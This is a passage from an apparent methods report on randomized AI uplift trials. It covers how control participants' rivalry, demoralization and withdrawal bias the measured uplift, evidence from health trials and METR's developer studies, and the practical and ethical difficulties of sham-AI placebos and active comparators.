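Economic games offer some evidence about how people without AI regard those who have it. Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, recruited 570 people online and kept 484 in the analysis. Some played a *trust game*, in which one player decides how much money to send to another. The amount is multiplied, typically by three, and the second player decides how much to return. Others played a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or act in their own interest. Depending on the condition, one player or neither could ask an AI chatbot for advice, and everyone knew who had access.

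Unequal access made no significant difference to how much people cooperated, but players without AI saw those who had it as more competitive and less warm, and expected less cooperation from them in the trust game. Missing out on AI may therefore encourage people to see its users as opponents, which is one of the conditions for rivalry. Shen and colleagues measured choices about cooperating and sharing money, which players can't improve by trying harder, so the results don't show whether people without AI would also work harder.

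Evidence from other settings is mixed. Hnilo's control farmers seemed to try to keep up with the treated ones, but *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* found that people became less persistent after losing access to an AI assistant. Those people had first got used to help, so the result may apply better to regular AI users than to scientists who have always worked without AI.

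None of the uplift trials described so far estimates rivalry. A control group that scores well may be competing, or its members may simply be good at the task. To tell the difference, researchers would need a group of similar people who did the same task without AI and didn't know that anyone else had it. Hong and colleagues had no such group. Their control participants' growing belief in AI doesn't show whether they were competing, because that belief could make one person work harder and discourage another.

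### How rivalry could hide a dangerous tool

In the running example, rivalry adds 4 points to the control group's average, so the trial shows an uplift of 9 instead of 13. A developer that had decided to add safeguards if uplift reached 12 would release the model without them, even though people who get the model will score 13 points higher than before. In a control group of six, two people who each scored 12 points above their usual level would be enough to cause this mistake.

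*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists complacency and too little investment in safety among the dangers of underestimating AI. Rivalry is a particular concern here because its effect on the results can seem reassuring. When skilled biologists do nearly as well without a model as with it, readers will naturally conclude that the model adds little to what skilled people can already do.

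In a biology trial, a control group that works unusually hard out of rivalry may be a better guide to what someone who wanted to build a weapon could do without AI, because that person would probably be more determined than a participant paid by the hour. But the same person would be just as determined with AI, and rivalry among the controls doesn't make the AI group work harder. The trial would then compare determined people without AI with ordinary participants who have it. If determination also helps people who have AI, that comparison understates what the model adds for both determined and ordinary users.

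## Resentful demoralization and withdrawal

Missing out on AI may discourage control participants instead of making them competitive. A discouraged biologist may stay until the end of a trial but read and check less. She may leave her hardest tasks unfinished or drop out. If she expects to feel this way, she may not sign up.

Low effort produces a low score, an abandoned task produces a missing score, and a refusal to join goes unrecorded unless the organisers count refusals. Someone who refuses before random assignment isn't strictly a case of resentful demoralization, since nobody has denied her AI yet. But the same dislike of working without AI can cause all three reactions.

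### Why the disappointment falls on one group

Suppose 100 scientists join an AI trial and 80 of them hope to get the AI. Random assignment should put about 40 of those 80 in each group of 50. The groups then have the same preferences, but about 80% of the AI group are pleased with their assignment and about 80% of the control group are disappointed. A larger trial would have the same imbalance. Strayhorn (2021), in *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials*, uses these numbers for a trial comparing a drug with psychotherapy, and argues that randomization can't balance how satisfied people are with their assignment.

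Recruiting 50 people who want AI and 50 who don't would balance disappointment between the AI and no-AI groups, but scientists who prefer to work without AI may be hard to recruit for an AI trial. Strayhorn adds that missing out on one option may affect people more than missing out on the other. Letting participants choose their group would give everyone the option they prefer, but the groups might then also differ in ability.

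Preferences vary widely between trials. *Patients' preferences within randomised trials* (2008), by the Preference Collaborative Review Group, used data from 11 medical trials that had asked patients which treatment they wanted before assigning them at random. The share of patients with a preference ranged from 16% to 85% across the trials, with a median of 56%. In a back-pain trial that compared an exercise programme with usual care, all 118 patients with a preference wanted the programme. In another trial that compared group exercise with individual physiotherapy, 60 of the 70 patients with a preference wanted physiotherapy, the comparison treatment. An AI trial with an internet-only control group is more like the usual-care trial, because it offers the control group nothing new.

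### Rivalry and demoralization in the same trial

Interviews with patients show that people can react differently to the same disappointment. *Patient preferences and performance bias in a weight loss trial* (McCambridge, Sorhaindo and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 14 of the 381 participants in a London trial of a counselling programme. The control group received usual care from family doctors, but most interviewees had joined the trial to get a new kind of help. All six interviewees in the counselling group were satisfied with their assignment, and seven of the eight in the control group were disappointed.

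One control participant was "totally disgusted", felt that nobody wanted to help her, and had put on weight. Another said that knowing about the trial had "spurred" them on to ask their doctor what was available. A third was disappointed at missing the "favored group" and decided to take control of her weight herself.

Norris, Poltawski and colleagues (2019), in *Hope and despair*, found a similar mixture in a small trial of a 12-week exercise programme for stroke survivors. They interviewed ten controls about six months after random assignment. Six had not minded much, and two of them were somewhat relieved to avoid the programme. Four had reacted badly, and one of them left the trial as a result. Being a control also prompted four of the ten to act. One joined a gym immediately. Another set goals with his carer, and they followed their own exercise regime. The carer told the interviewer,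 "I will do what I can to prove everyone wrong."

The carer's remark sounds resentful, but the resentment led to more effort. Resentment therefore does not always lead to demoralization, and members of the same control group can show either rivalry or demoralization. The group's average may then hide how strongly its members reacted, as in the earlier example where half the controls reacted each way.

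A Swedish trial of a text-message programme for students who smoked gives some idea of how common each reaction can be. *Exploring the Experiences of Individuals Allocated to a Control Setting* (Müssener, Linderoth and Bendtsen, 2019) reports a survey of the trial's 763 controls, who knew they would get the programme after the trial. Of the 258 who replied, 61% had felt frustrated, irritated or disappointed. Also, 61% had put off quitting until they could use the programme, while 30% had tried to quit without help. Some may have waited because help was coming, not because they were resentful. Only a third of the controls replied, so the true percentages could be quite different.

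Other control groups have been less upset or have stayed committed despite their disappointment. In *A Text Message–Based Intervention Targeting Alcohol Consumption Among University Students*, only 28% of the 129 controls who answered were disappointed, and 3% said they had decided to wait for the programme. In *Disappointment and adherence among parents of newborns allocated to the control group*, Petersen, Zoffmann and colleagues (2014) interviewed 23 Danish families whose babies had not received the vaccine in a trial. Nearly all were disappointed, but every family wanted to continue with the trial, though one had obtained the vaccine elsewhere.

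A biologist who spends 16 hours without a chatbot loses much less than a stroke patient who misses out on rehabilitation, so she may be less disappointed. But unlike the patients, who had never had the new programme, she may be giving up a tool she uses every day.

### Whether disappointment changes results

Interviews can show how people felt and what they say they did, but not whether the control group's results changed. In the weight-loss trial, the two groups didn't differ in weight loss, the main outcome. McCambridge and colleagues saw signs of both rivalry and demoralization but found no strong evidence that the results were biased in either direction.

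The Preference Collaborative Review Group pooled eight trials of treatments for back, neck and shoulder pain to test whether patients' preferences affected their outcomes. It compared patients who got the treatment they wanted, patients who didn't, and patients who had no preference. Those who got their choice improved by 0.16 standard deviations more than those with no preference (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.31). Those who didn't get their choice did about as well as those with no preference, with a difference of 0.01 (−0.14 to 0.16). They were also more likely to return their questionnaires, with data missing for 8% of them compared with 15% of patients with no preference. The group concluded that its results gave no evidence of resentful demoralization.

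These figures allow a rough estimate of the bias in a trial where 80% of participants want the AI. Patients who got the treatment they wanted did about 0.15 standard deviations better than those who were denied it. If the same were true in the AI trial, 80% of the AI group would have this advantage, compared with 20% of the control group, so the measured difference would rise by 60% of 0.15, or 0.09 standard deviations. The evidence is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of 0.2. Most of the bias would come from the AI group's enthusiasm rather than the control group's resentment, because the disappointed patients did no worse than the indifferent ones.

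The pain trials are an imperfect guide to trials of expert performance. Patients rated their own pain and disability, and pleased patients may give more favourable ratings. Most of the trials also offered both groups an active treatment, which may have reduced the disappointment of missing out on the preferred one. *The effect of patients’ preference on outcome* reports a trial of wart treatments in which health professionals assessed the outcome. It found no evidence that getting the preferred treatment improved the result, or that missing out on it made patients more likely to leave the trial.

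Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, came closer to isolating the effect of being a control. They sent personalized feedback to 185 problem drinkers in Toronto. They told a random half that the feedback was the treatment, and the other half that it was just information while they waited four weeks for the treatment. In the terms used earlier, everyone had the same tool and only their awareness differed.

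Four weeks later, 27.6% of the people who thought they had been treated were drinking within safe limits, compared with 13.6% of those who thought they were waiting. But Cunningham and colleagues had not planned to use this measure, and their three planned measures showed no overall difference. The effect seemed to occur mainly among people who had already started trying to change. In that half of the sample, those who thought they were waiting had about 21 drinks a week, compared with 14 or 15 for those who thought they had been treated. In the other half, both groups drank about the same amount.

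This could be demoralization among the people who most wanted help, but they may have waited because the letter seemed to ask them to. Cunningham and colleagues say that future research will have to separate the two explanations. People may also have read the feedback more carefully when they thought it was the treatment. In a later trial, Kypri, Wilson and colleagues (2015) told some students that they were in the intervention group and others that they were controls. Students in the supposed intervention group reported drinking 3% less, with a confidence interval from 7% less to 2% more (*Effects of study design and allocation on self-reported alcohol consumption*).

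Overall, the health trials provide little evidence that disappointment makes results much worse. But none of them measured performance on long, demanding work, where a discouraged participant can lose points just by stopping early.

### Developers who avoid working without AI

The clearest evidence of withdrawal from an AI trial comes from METR's second experiment with software developers, which began in August 2025. In a February update, METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers with a median of 10 years' experience, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. The developers contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. As before, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task.

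The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect or slowed developers down slightly.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because some developers refused to join and others took part but held back tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

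Some developers were also less likely to finish a task once they learned that they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of these tasks. Rivalry with colleagues who had AI is an unlikely explanation, because every developer could use AI on some tasks and not on others. They seem to have disliked doing the work by hand.

METR attributes the increase in refusals mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, and says the pay cut probably contributed. Its interviews and surveys support this explanation, but pay and tools both changed between the two trials, so the data can't show how much each mattered.

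The argument for a larger speedup also assumes that AI would have saved the most time on the tasks that developers held back. That is plausible, but developers in the first trial expected AI to save them time, and it slowed them down. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the released data to test whether developers' expectations predicted the speedup. The speedup was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This supports METR's argument, but TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger contrast, and didn't estimate the uncertainty.

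TFD roughly adjusts for the missing work and estimates a speedup of about 20%. This assumes that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the data. Adjusting only for missing tasks would raise the estimate from 6% to about 10%. The rest of the increase depends on the missing developers resembling the one with the highest estimated speedup, 25%. TFD deliberately uses values that favour a large speedup and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. METR says that the refusals seem to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

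The experiment had other problems too. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long tasks took. Others reported that the quality of their work varied with whether they could use AI. METR considers its results only very weak evidence of how much the speedup has grown since early 2025. In May 2026 METR turned to a survey, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but warned that people find it difficult to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

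### How each reaction biases the result

Suppose that AI raises the average score from 50 to 60, and ignore any expectancy effect in the AI group. The table shows what a trial would find after each reaction. For the rows about refusal, AI adds 15 points for half of the 100 potential participants and 5 for the other half. For the rows about dropout, half the controls would score 60 and half would score 40. (The numbers are invented.)

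| Reaction | Measured uplift, where the tool effect is 10 |
|---|---|
| Controls try less hard and lose 6 points on average | 16 |
| 30 of the 50 people who would gain most refuse to join | 7.9 |
| 30 of the 50 people who would gain least refuse to join | 12.1 |
| Half of the weaker controls drop out | 6.7 |
| Half of the stronger controls drop out | 13.3 |

Low effort among controls biases the comparison between the groups. Refusals don't, but they limit the result to the people who agreed to take part. In the second row, 7.9 is the correct average for the 70 people who took part, but it is too low for the original 100 because many of those who would have gained most refused. If sceptics refused because they didn't want to work *with* AI, the average would be too high instead.

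The effect of dropout depends on who leaves, and resentful controls may not be the most likely to leave. In *Randomised Controlled Feasibility Trial of an Evidence-Informed Behavioural Intervention for Obese Adults*, three controls (10.7%) left because they were disappointed with their assignment, but the trial lost track of 39.6% of the treated group. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of clinical effectiveness of self-management interventions*, which covers Parkinson's disease, found that most controlled trials lost more people from the treated group. In the one exception, the control group's dropout rate was double the treated group's, and disappointment was the suspected reason.

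Treated patients often have to attend classes or change their habits, which gives them reasons to leave a trial that a scientist with a chatbot doesn't have. Some people also dislike being assigned to the more ambitious treatment. In *A randomized clinical trial to assess the influence of a three months...*, which tested exercise programmes in patients with lung disease, nine people were unhappy with their assignment and never started, six assigned to individualized gym training and three to a standard set of exercises. An expert who distrusts AI might similarly leave after learning that she has to use it.

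Disappointed controls may be especially likely to leave soon after they learn their assignment. *Treating major depression with yoga* suggests this because 83% of the participants who attended their first session, in either group, stayed in the trial. It proposes telling participants their assignment only when they arrive for that session. This might reduce early dropout in an AI trial, but participants who stay could still put in less effort.

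Unfinished tasks can bias a trial in either direction, depending on how it measures performance. If a biologist working without AI gives up on a plan and graders score it as zero, the control group's average falls and AI looks more useful. If a developer gives up on her slowest tasks without AI and the trial times only finished work, unaided work looks faster than it is and AI looks less useful. METR's analysis appears to adjust for how long developers expected each task to take, but it can't adjust for difficulties they discovered only after starting.

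Several of these biases can occur in the same trial. The scientists who are keenest on AI may refuse to join, which lowers the measured uplift, while the controls who do join may become demoralized, which raises it. The refusals are a particular concern in a trial of misuse risk, because people who can't imagine working without AI may also be the most skilled at using it. A trial without them could underestimate how much a model would help a capable and practised user.

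### Lost habits and lost motivation

An expert may do worse without AI even if she isn't resentful and tries as hard as she can. For example, a biologist who has used AI to plan experiments every day for two years might have forgotten which databases to search and lost her routine for checking a plan by hand. She would have scored 50 on the trial's task before those two years, but now she scores 44 in the control group. A second biologist has kept up her old skills and could still score 50, but she is annoyed at missing out on the AI, stops early and also scores 44.

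Suppose that either biologist would score 60 with AI. The measured difference is 16 points for both, but the tool effect isn't the same:

| | Lost habit | Resentment |
|---|---|---|
| Score without AI on an ordinary day | 44 | 50 |
| Score in the control group | 44 | 44 |
| Awareness effect in the control group | 0 | −6 |
| Tool effect | 16 | 10 |

The first biologist would score 44 whenever she had to work without AI, whether because of a trial or a power cut. Her 16-point difference therefore measures how much she now depends on AI, but it exaggerates how much AI has improved her work, because she could score 50 before she started using it. For the second biologist, 16 is too high as a measure of either, because 6 of the points come from her reaction to the trial.

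*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* shows that losing access to AI can make people do worse even when they don't know of anyone else who still has it. In its largest experiment (585 people in the final analysis), some participants had a chatbot for 11 fraction problems and then lost it without warning. On the last three problems, which everyone did unaided, they got 71% right, while people who had never had the chatbot got 77%. They also skipped more problems (10% against 7%), but that difference could be due to chance. In a similar experiment on reading, those who lost the chatbot got 76% right and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for those who had never had it.

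The researchers suggest that quick answers from AI change people's sense of how long a task should take, so unaided work feels harder. They also suggest that people miss the practice that would show them what they can do alone. Both explanations fit the developer who compared unaided work to walking after getting used to Uber. But participants may also have been irritated when they lost the chatbot. They had used it for only 10 to 15 minutes, and the researchers tested them immediately afterwards. The experiments can't show how years of use affect an expert or how quickly she would recover.

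These results also mean that giving up easily isn't a reliable sign of resentment, because people who have got used to AI may give up easily too. The problem may be worse in trials where each person alternates between working with and without AI. If using AI on one task makes people less persistent on the next, the trial design lowers the unaided scores and inflates the measured uplift.

The two causes should produce different patterns. Lost habits should matter most for people who used AI heavily before the trial, and their scores should recover as they practise without it. Resentment should depend more on how much people wanted to be in the AI group than on how much they had used AI before. Practice wouldn't necessarily reduce it, and it might grow during the trial. In a small trial, though, the heaviest users may also be the people who most wanted the AI, which would make the patterns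 hard to separate.

The distinction matters when a developer is deciding whether to release a new model. A trial that takes away all of the controls' AI tools measures their dependence on AI in general, even if none of them is resentful. The first biologist's 16 points include the effect of losing the older chatbots, which she would still have if the developer never released the new one.

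## Sham AI tools as a placebo

Drug trials deal with hope and disappointment by giving the control group a placebo, such as a pill without the drug, so that both groups believe the same thing about their treatment. In an AI trial, the placebo would be a *sham tool*. Control participants would believe they had a working AI, although it gave them no real assistance. They would then have no reason to feel left out or to compete with a better-equipped group.

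### What an AI placebo must do

A placebo has to produce the same beliefs as the treatment while lacking its active part. *A multimodal intervention of manual therapy, exercise, and psychological management*, the plan for a trial in people with painful nerve damage from diabetes, describes a control treatment meant to isolate the effects of the components under study, keep patients from knowing their group, and balance expectancy effects between the groups. Control patients see the same therapists as the others, but the therapists use minimal force and leave out certain exercises.

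To design a sham AI, researchers must first decide what the active part of the real one is. A chatbot supplies facts, suggests plans and catches mistakes. It also makes people put their problem into words, which may help them even when the reply is useless. If a trial is meant to measure the effect of the model's answers, the sham should give the control group this side benefit too. If the trial is meant to measure the effect of having any chatbot at all, the benefit is part of the treatment, and a sham with a chat window would wrongly give it to the control group.

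A participant given the sham must also believe that she has an AI, that it is about as good as the one under study, and that it will help with this particular task. These beliefs must last for the whole trial. If a biologist stops believing in her assistant after the first of 16 hours, she spends the other 15 as an ordinary control participant who also resents the sham.

Finally, the sham must not harm performance. Wrong advice would lower the control group's scores and make the real AI look better than it is.

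Patients can't see whether a pill contains its active ingredient, but a chatbot's active ingredient is the text of its answers, which participants read and experts can judge. Experts soon notice when a chatbot's answers are empty or wrong, and a chatbot that gives useful answers is no longer a sham.

### Shams that participants can't check

The sham-AI experiments avoided this problem by telling participants that the AI did something they could not see. In Kloft and colleagues' letter task, the AI supposedly adjusted the pace, and participants had no good way to tell such adjustments from random variation. Kosch and colleagues showed people their own webcam picture with an animation that suggested constant analysis, and had some of them solve five puzzles to "calibrate" the AI.

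One of their descriptions included the checkable claim that puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. The puzzles did not adapt in this way, but people who had read this description rated them as more responsive to their performance than the control group did (23.5 against 17.4 on a scale from 5 to 35).

Von Felten and colleagues used props to make their AI mouse convincing. They staged a small connection error, displayed fake login steps, and had students rest a hand on a sensor that measured nothing. But students rated the mouse's usability at 73 out of 100 with the sensor and 83 without any supposed AI, though the difference was not statistically significant in the team's more cautious test. One student described having to concentrate on the hand. A sham that distracts people could lower the control group's scores for reasons unrelated to belief.

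The participants in these experiments had little idea how the supposed systems should behave, whereas a biologist who uses a chatbot every day knows well what one can do.

### Candidates for a trial with experts

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group a "place-holder" interface, with the same layout as the AI group's but with the AI features disabled. This keeps researchers from mistaking the benefit of a better-designed screen for a benefit of AI. But a participant whose chat box doesn't work knows that she is in the control group, so rivalry and demoralization can still bias the result. Looking at a disabled chat box for 16 hours might make demoralization worse. The guidelines also list a "placebo interface" among the possible control conditions, but a disabled interface isn't a placebo in the sense that drug researchers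 use.

*Scripted replies.* A sham tool could answer every question with prepared text, such as advice to list one's assumptions or to check a step against the literature. For a few minutes, a participant might believe she had a real but mediocre AI. The replies would help her only by prompting her to think. Once she asked a specific technical question and got a general answer, she would suspect the tool was broken or fake. She might then do worse than an ordinary control participant because she had lost time and felt cheated. That would probably make the measured uplift too large. Researchers could write specific replies to the questions they expect, but these would help her if correct and mislead her if wrong.

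Researchers could secretly give the control group a weaker model, either smaller or older. Its answers would be fluent and specific, so participants might believe they had a good AI for longer than they would with a script. Morabito and colleagues' experiment suggests that a false description can change how people work with a chatbot, at least for one session. An expert might still notice kinds of mistakes she hadn't seen a chatbot make in a year.

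The bigger problem is that a weak model still helps. Suppose the AI under study adds 10 points, the weak one adds 4, and both groups hold the same beliefs. The trial will show an uplift of 6. That is the right figure for how much better one model is than the other, but it is too small as an estimate of what AI adds to unaided work. If the researchers instead set up the model to give bad advice, and this costs participants 3 points, the trial will show 13. In between, there may be a model whose help and harm cancel out. But to find it, researchers would need to know how people perform without any tool and without a reaction to missing out, which is what the placebo was supposed to reveal. (Openly telling participants that they have an older model is a different design, which doesn't need a sham.)

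*Search results presented as AI output.* A tool could show passages from an ordinary web search as though an AI had produced them. This would work better in trials where participants look up facts than in trials where they hold conversations. Participants would see relevant text and might believe an AI had chosen it, which is partly true because search engines use machine learning to rank pages. If the control group can already search the web, the tool would help them only by saving time, which would make uplift look slightly too small. The deception would fail if a participant asked a follow-up question or recognized a passage from a website, and any resentment would then raise the uplift estimate. Researchers would also have to keep AI-written summaries out of the results, as Hong and colleagues did for their control group.

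*Real output on irrelevant matters.* The control group could have a current model that works only on things that barely affect the score, such as formatting references. Researchers could then truthfully tell participants that they had a good AI. Biologists might not be surprised when it refused a technical question, since developers restrict what public models reveal about sensitive biology. But after a few refusals they would stop expecting it to help with the task, and that expectation is the one most likely to affect their effort. If disappointment made them try less hard, uplift would look too large. Help with side tasks would make uplift look smaller, because it would free time for the main task, and tidier prose might earn a written protocol a better grade.

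The weakened model comes closest to matching the AI group's beliefs but also gives the most help, while the placeholder gives no help and doesn't match those beliefs at all. None of the five shams is likely to give an expert the same expectations as someone with a working chatbot throughout a trial without also improving her work.

### The balanced placebo design

An ordinary placebo trial tells everyone the same thing and varies the treatment. The *balanced placebo design* varies both what researchers tell people and what they give them, in every combination. Psychologists made the design well known through alcohol studies, in which they served people either vodka and tonic or plain tonic, and told half of each group that the drink contained vodka and the other half that it didn't. The design requires telling half the participants something false. Chassang and colleagues' two-by-two trial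 avoids this deception by telling everyone their true odds of treatment.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that people score 50 on average with no tool and no reaction to their assignment. The tool adds 10 points, believing they have AI adds 3, and believing they have missed out on it subtracts 6.

| | Told they have AI | Told they don't have AI | Effect of what they are told |
|---|---|---|---|
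| Given AI | 63 | 54 | 9 |
| Not given AI | 53 | 44 | 9 |
| Effect of the tool | 10 | 10 | |

An ordinary AI-access trial includes only the people who are told the truth, so it measures an uplift of 19 points (63 − 44). The full table separates this uplift into a tool effect of 10 points, which is the difference within each column between people who hold the same belief, and a belief effect of 9 points, which is the difference within each row between people who have the same tool.

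The tool effect can differ between the two columns. If 2 of the 3 expectancy points come from questioning the AI more persistently, as in the earlier variant of this example, people with a sham can't gain those points, so they average 51 instead of 53. The tool effect is then 12 points in the first column and 10 in the second, an interaction that a two-group trial can't detect.

Even with four groups, researchers can't tell how much of the 9-point gap comes from hope and how much from disappointment. They would need a fifth group that worked without AI and didn't know about the other conditions.

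With a visible chatbot, researchers can fill only the two cells that an ordinary trial already has, in which people have AI and know it or lack AI and know it. They can't fill the cell for people who have AI but believe they don't, because nobody can use a chatbot for hours and think they have no AI. Researchers could say that human experts were typing the replies, but participants would then believe they had another kind of help. The cell for people who believe they have AI but don't requires a sham chatbot that experts trust, and no sham can keep their trust for more than a short time.

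Researchers can vary how good people think a visible chatbot is, and Morabito and colleagues did so at random. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) predicts that people who choose a model advertised as weaker will be less satisfied with it, even if the underlying technology is the same. That comparison would be harder to interpret than a randomized one, because people who choose the weaker model may differ from people who don't.

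All four cells are possible when the AI works in the background. Suppose biologists search a database of papers, and an AI reorders the results for half of them. Researchers can tell any participant that an AI is or isn't ranking her results, and she can't easily check. Kosch and colleagues describe a similar study by Spiel and colleagues that filled two of the cells. In a version of Tetris, the speed of the falling pieces adapted to each player's performance and eye movements. One group knew about the adaptation and the other didn't. The speed differed significantly between the groups, which suggests that knowing about the adaptation changed how people played.

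The sham-AI experiments fill the other two cells, but they used different tasks and different people, so researchers can't combine the results into one table. Even if they had a full table for a background AI, they couldn't learn much about chatbots from it, because a tool that reorders search results gives different help from one that answers questions.

### Placebo controls in computing research

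Kosch and colleagues distinguish placebo studies from placebo-controlled studies. A *placebo study* compares a sham with no treatment to measure the effect of belief. A *placebo-controlled study* compares a working system, such as a brain-computer interface, with a sham version to measure the system's effect. Their own experiments, and those of Kloft and von Felten, are placebo studies. These experiments show that people can believe in an AI they cannot see, but they do not show that a sham can replace a working system in a trial.

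Kosch and colleagues searched a large library of computing publications for placebo-controlled studies in human-computer interaction and found few. Their search returned 420 publications, and 27 remained after they removed the medical ones. Only four of the 27 used a placebo control.

Kloft and colleagues recommend testing a non-functional AI alongside the functional one. *Evaluating Interactive AI* (Villa, Welsch and Denisova, 2024) describes a workshop that teaches researchers to build placebo controls into their experiments.

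Von Felten and colleagues also favour such controls in general, but they left a real AI mouse out of their own experiment because each student used every version in turn, and experience with real assistance could have affected how they responded to later versions. This problem would be severe in a trial that gave the same expert a real chatbot and then a sham.

### Placebo controls in health trials

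Medical researchers have more experience with placebos, but they haven't settled on one for chatbots. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, March 2026) is a plan to review the control groups in trials of health chatbots for patients. For each trial, the reviewers will record the type of control, the reasons for choosing it and who was blinded, and judge whether the control accounts adequately for placebo effects. They will also explore whether trials with certain controls are more likely to report a benefit.

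A team planning a review of chatbot trials argues that a control may need to match the chatbot's look and level of interaction, as well as the time and attention that patients give it. A control that engages people too little can inflate the chatbot's apparent benefit, and one with active elements can hide it. The team expects to find that many trials define their controls inconsistently, justify them poorly and match them badly, but it had not started screening studies when it submitted its plan, and no results seem to have come out since.

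Trials of therapy chatbots give an early indication of whether unengaging controls inflate the benefit of an AI tool. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* compared results for depression by type of control. Five studies gave the control group a book-based treatment, three put it on a waiting list and two gave it conventional care, so none of these controls was a sham chatbot. The chatbots' advantage was 0.53 standard deviations over books and 0.19 over waiting lists, and it was not statistically significant over conventional care. If unengaging controls inflate the benefit, the advantage should be largest over waiting lists, which give patients nothing to do, but it was larger over books. This is a weak test, because the comparison is between separate trials, which may also have differed in their chatbots and patients.

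*Digital Mental Health Research Priorities* argues that controls should match a treatment's credibility and the expectations it creates. It cites evidence that people found collections of popular online content almost as credible as purpose-built digital treatments, and that the two raised similar expectations. The outcomes differed by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

In a pilot study that the same article cites, a general-purpose language model reduced symptoms of depression about as much as a purpose-built mental health chatbot, and both did better than assessment alone. The general model could count as a placebo if the purpose-built chatbot works through a structured therapeutic method, which the general model may lack, but not if it works through responsive conversation, which both provide.

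A placebo that is convincing in a trial of a therapy chatbot might not convince a biologist, because she can check a chatbot's answers against what she knows. Someone who wants support may find a conversation worthwhile without knowing which parts of it are meant to be therapeutic.

Shams also take a lot of work to build. According to BMJ's *Placebos and ethics in digital therapeutics* (2026), developers spend months on a sham for a single product and often run separate feasibility studies for it. The post accepts sham-controlled trials in general but questions whether low-risk tools need them. That doubt wouldn't apply to a trial that informs the release of a potentially dangerous model. But the work could be even harder to justify there, because a sham built for one biology task might not work for another, and a new model could make it look outdated within months.

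### Deception and consent

The guidelines for AI trials permit deception if an ethics board approves it and researchers explain it to participants afterwards. Under the same guidelines, researchers should tell participants about AI involvement and how the study handles their data. This disclosure is hard to reconcile with Kloft and colleagues' suggestion that researchers avoid mentioning the AI where they can. Hiding a real AI is also deception, and it may matter to participants for practical reasons, for instance if the tool sends their unpublished ideas to an AI company.

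A more honest option is to tell participants beforehand that their assistant may be real or a sham, and that they will find out which at the end. Patients in drug trials agree to similar uncertainty. But the warning would encourage experts to test their assistants and make those with the real AI doubt it. They might then rely on it less than if they knew it was real, so the trial could understate what they would achieve with it in ordinary use.

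Even small deceptions can have consequences. To make their fake sensor more convincing, von Felten and colleagues asked participants to confirm that they had no cardiovascular conditions, and excluded one person on this basis. A sham that gives wrong technical advice is more serious. Researchers would have to correct each false statement at the debriefing, and they shouldn't use such a sham in a physical laboratory, where following bad advice could be dangerous.

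Debriefing can also affect the results. Kosch and colleagues let people withdraw their data after learning of the deception, and Kloft and colleagues asked participants to consent again. These are reasonable protections, but people who have spent two days with a fake assistant may be more likely to withdraw than people who had a real one. If the worst scorers in the sham group withdraw most often, that group's average will rise and uplift will look too small.

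Using a sham AI may damage trust even after the trial ends. Few biologists are qualified for the most demanding studies, and many of them know one another. Once they hear that a trial used a fake AI, participants in the next one may waste time checking whether a real assistant is fake, or refuse to take part. The guidelines suggest offering control participants access to the AI afterwards, which might make up for some of the disappointment. In a trial of misuse risk, though, the developer may be unwilling to offer access because the model may be one it restricts.

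### Checking whether participants believed the sham

Researchers can't assume that a sham worked just because nobody complained. Von Felten and colleagues asked about deception at the end of their interviews, before the debriefing, and no participant reported suspecting it. Kloft and colleagues asked after revealing the truth, and fewer than half of participants said they had fully believed in the AI. The shams differed, but the timing of the question may also have mattered, because people who haven't yet been told about a deception may keep vague doubts to themselves.

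It would be better to ask both groups the same questions before the debriefing. Participants could estimate the chance that their assistant is a working, up-to-date AI, and how many points they expect it to add to their score. The second question matters because a participant given the sham may, unlike most of the AI group, believe that her AI is real but useless. If participants are asked only at the end, someone whose plan went badly may decide that her assistant must have been fake. Asking early avoids this but may make people suspicious.

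Excluding participants who saw through the sham can create a new bias, because the experts who notice that a chatbot's answers are empty are probably the ones who know the most. Suppose five of ten control participants see through the sham and score 56 on average, while the other five believe in it and score 48. The whole group averages 52. Removing the sceptics lowers the control average to 48 and adds 4 points to the measured uplift, even if seeing through the sham had no effect on their work. Researchers should therefore keep everyone in the main analysis and report how many believed in the sham and for how long.

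## Active comparators and other trial designs

Researchers can avoid the deception that a sham requires by giving control participants a tool that works, called an *active comparator*. If a biologist gets an older chatbot or a good specialist database, staff can tell her exactly what it is, and she has less reason to feel left out than someone with only a search engine. But her tool also helps her, so the trial no longer compares AI with unaided work.

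### What each comparator measures

Paskov and colleagues found that control groups in AI trials have had access to anything from basic internet search to human experts or other software. One interviewee noted that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a measured benefit is "always relative to something".

Suppose people average 50 with only the internet and 60 with a new model, and nobody reacts to their assignment. The table shows how the result depends on what the control group has. (The numbers are invented.)

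| Control group has | Control average | Measured difference | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 50 | 10 | Uplift over no AI |
| Older model | 56 | 4 | Added uplift over existing AI |
| New model without its biology help | 53 | 7 | The contribution of the biology help |
| Specialist search tool | 52 | 8 | The advantage over a good database |
| Human adviser | 62 | −2 | The advantage over expert advice |

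All five differences are correct, but they are answers to different questions.

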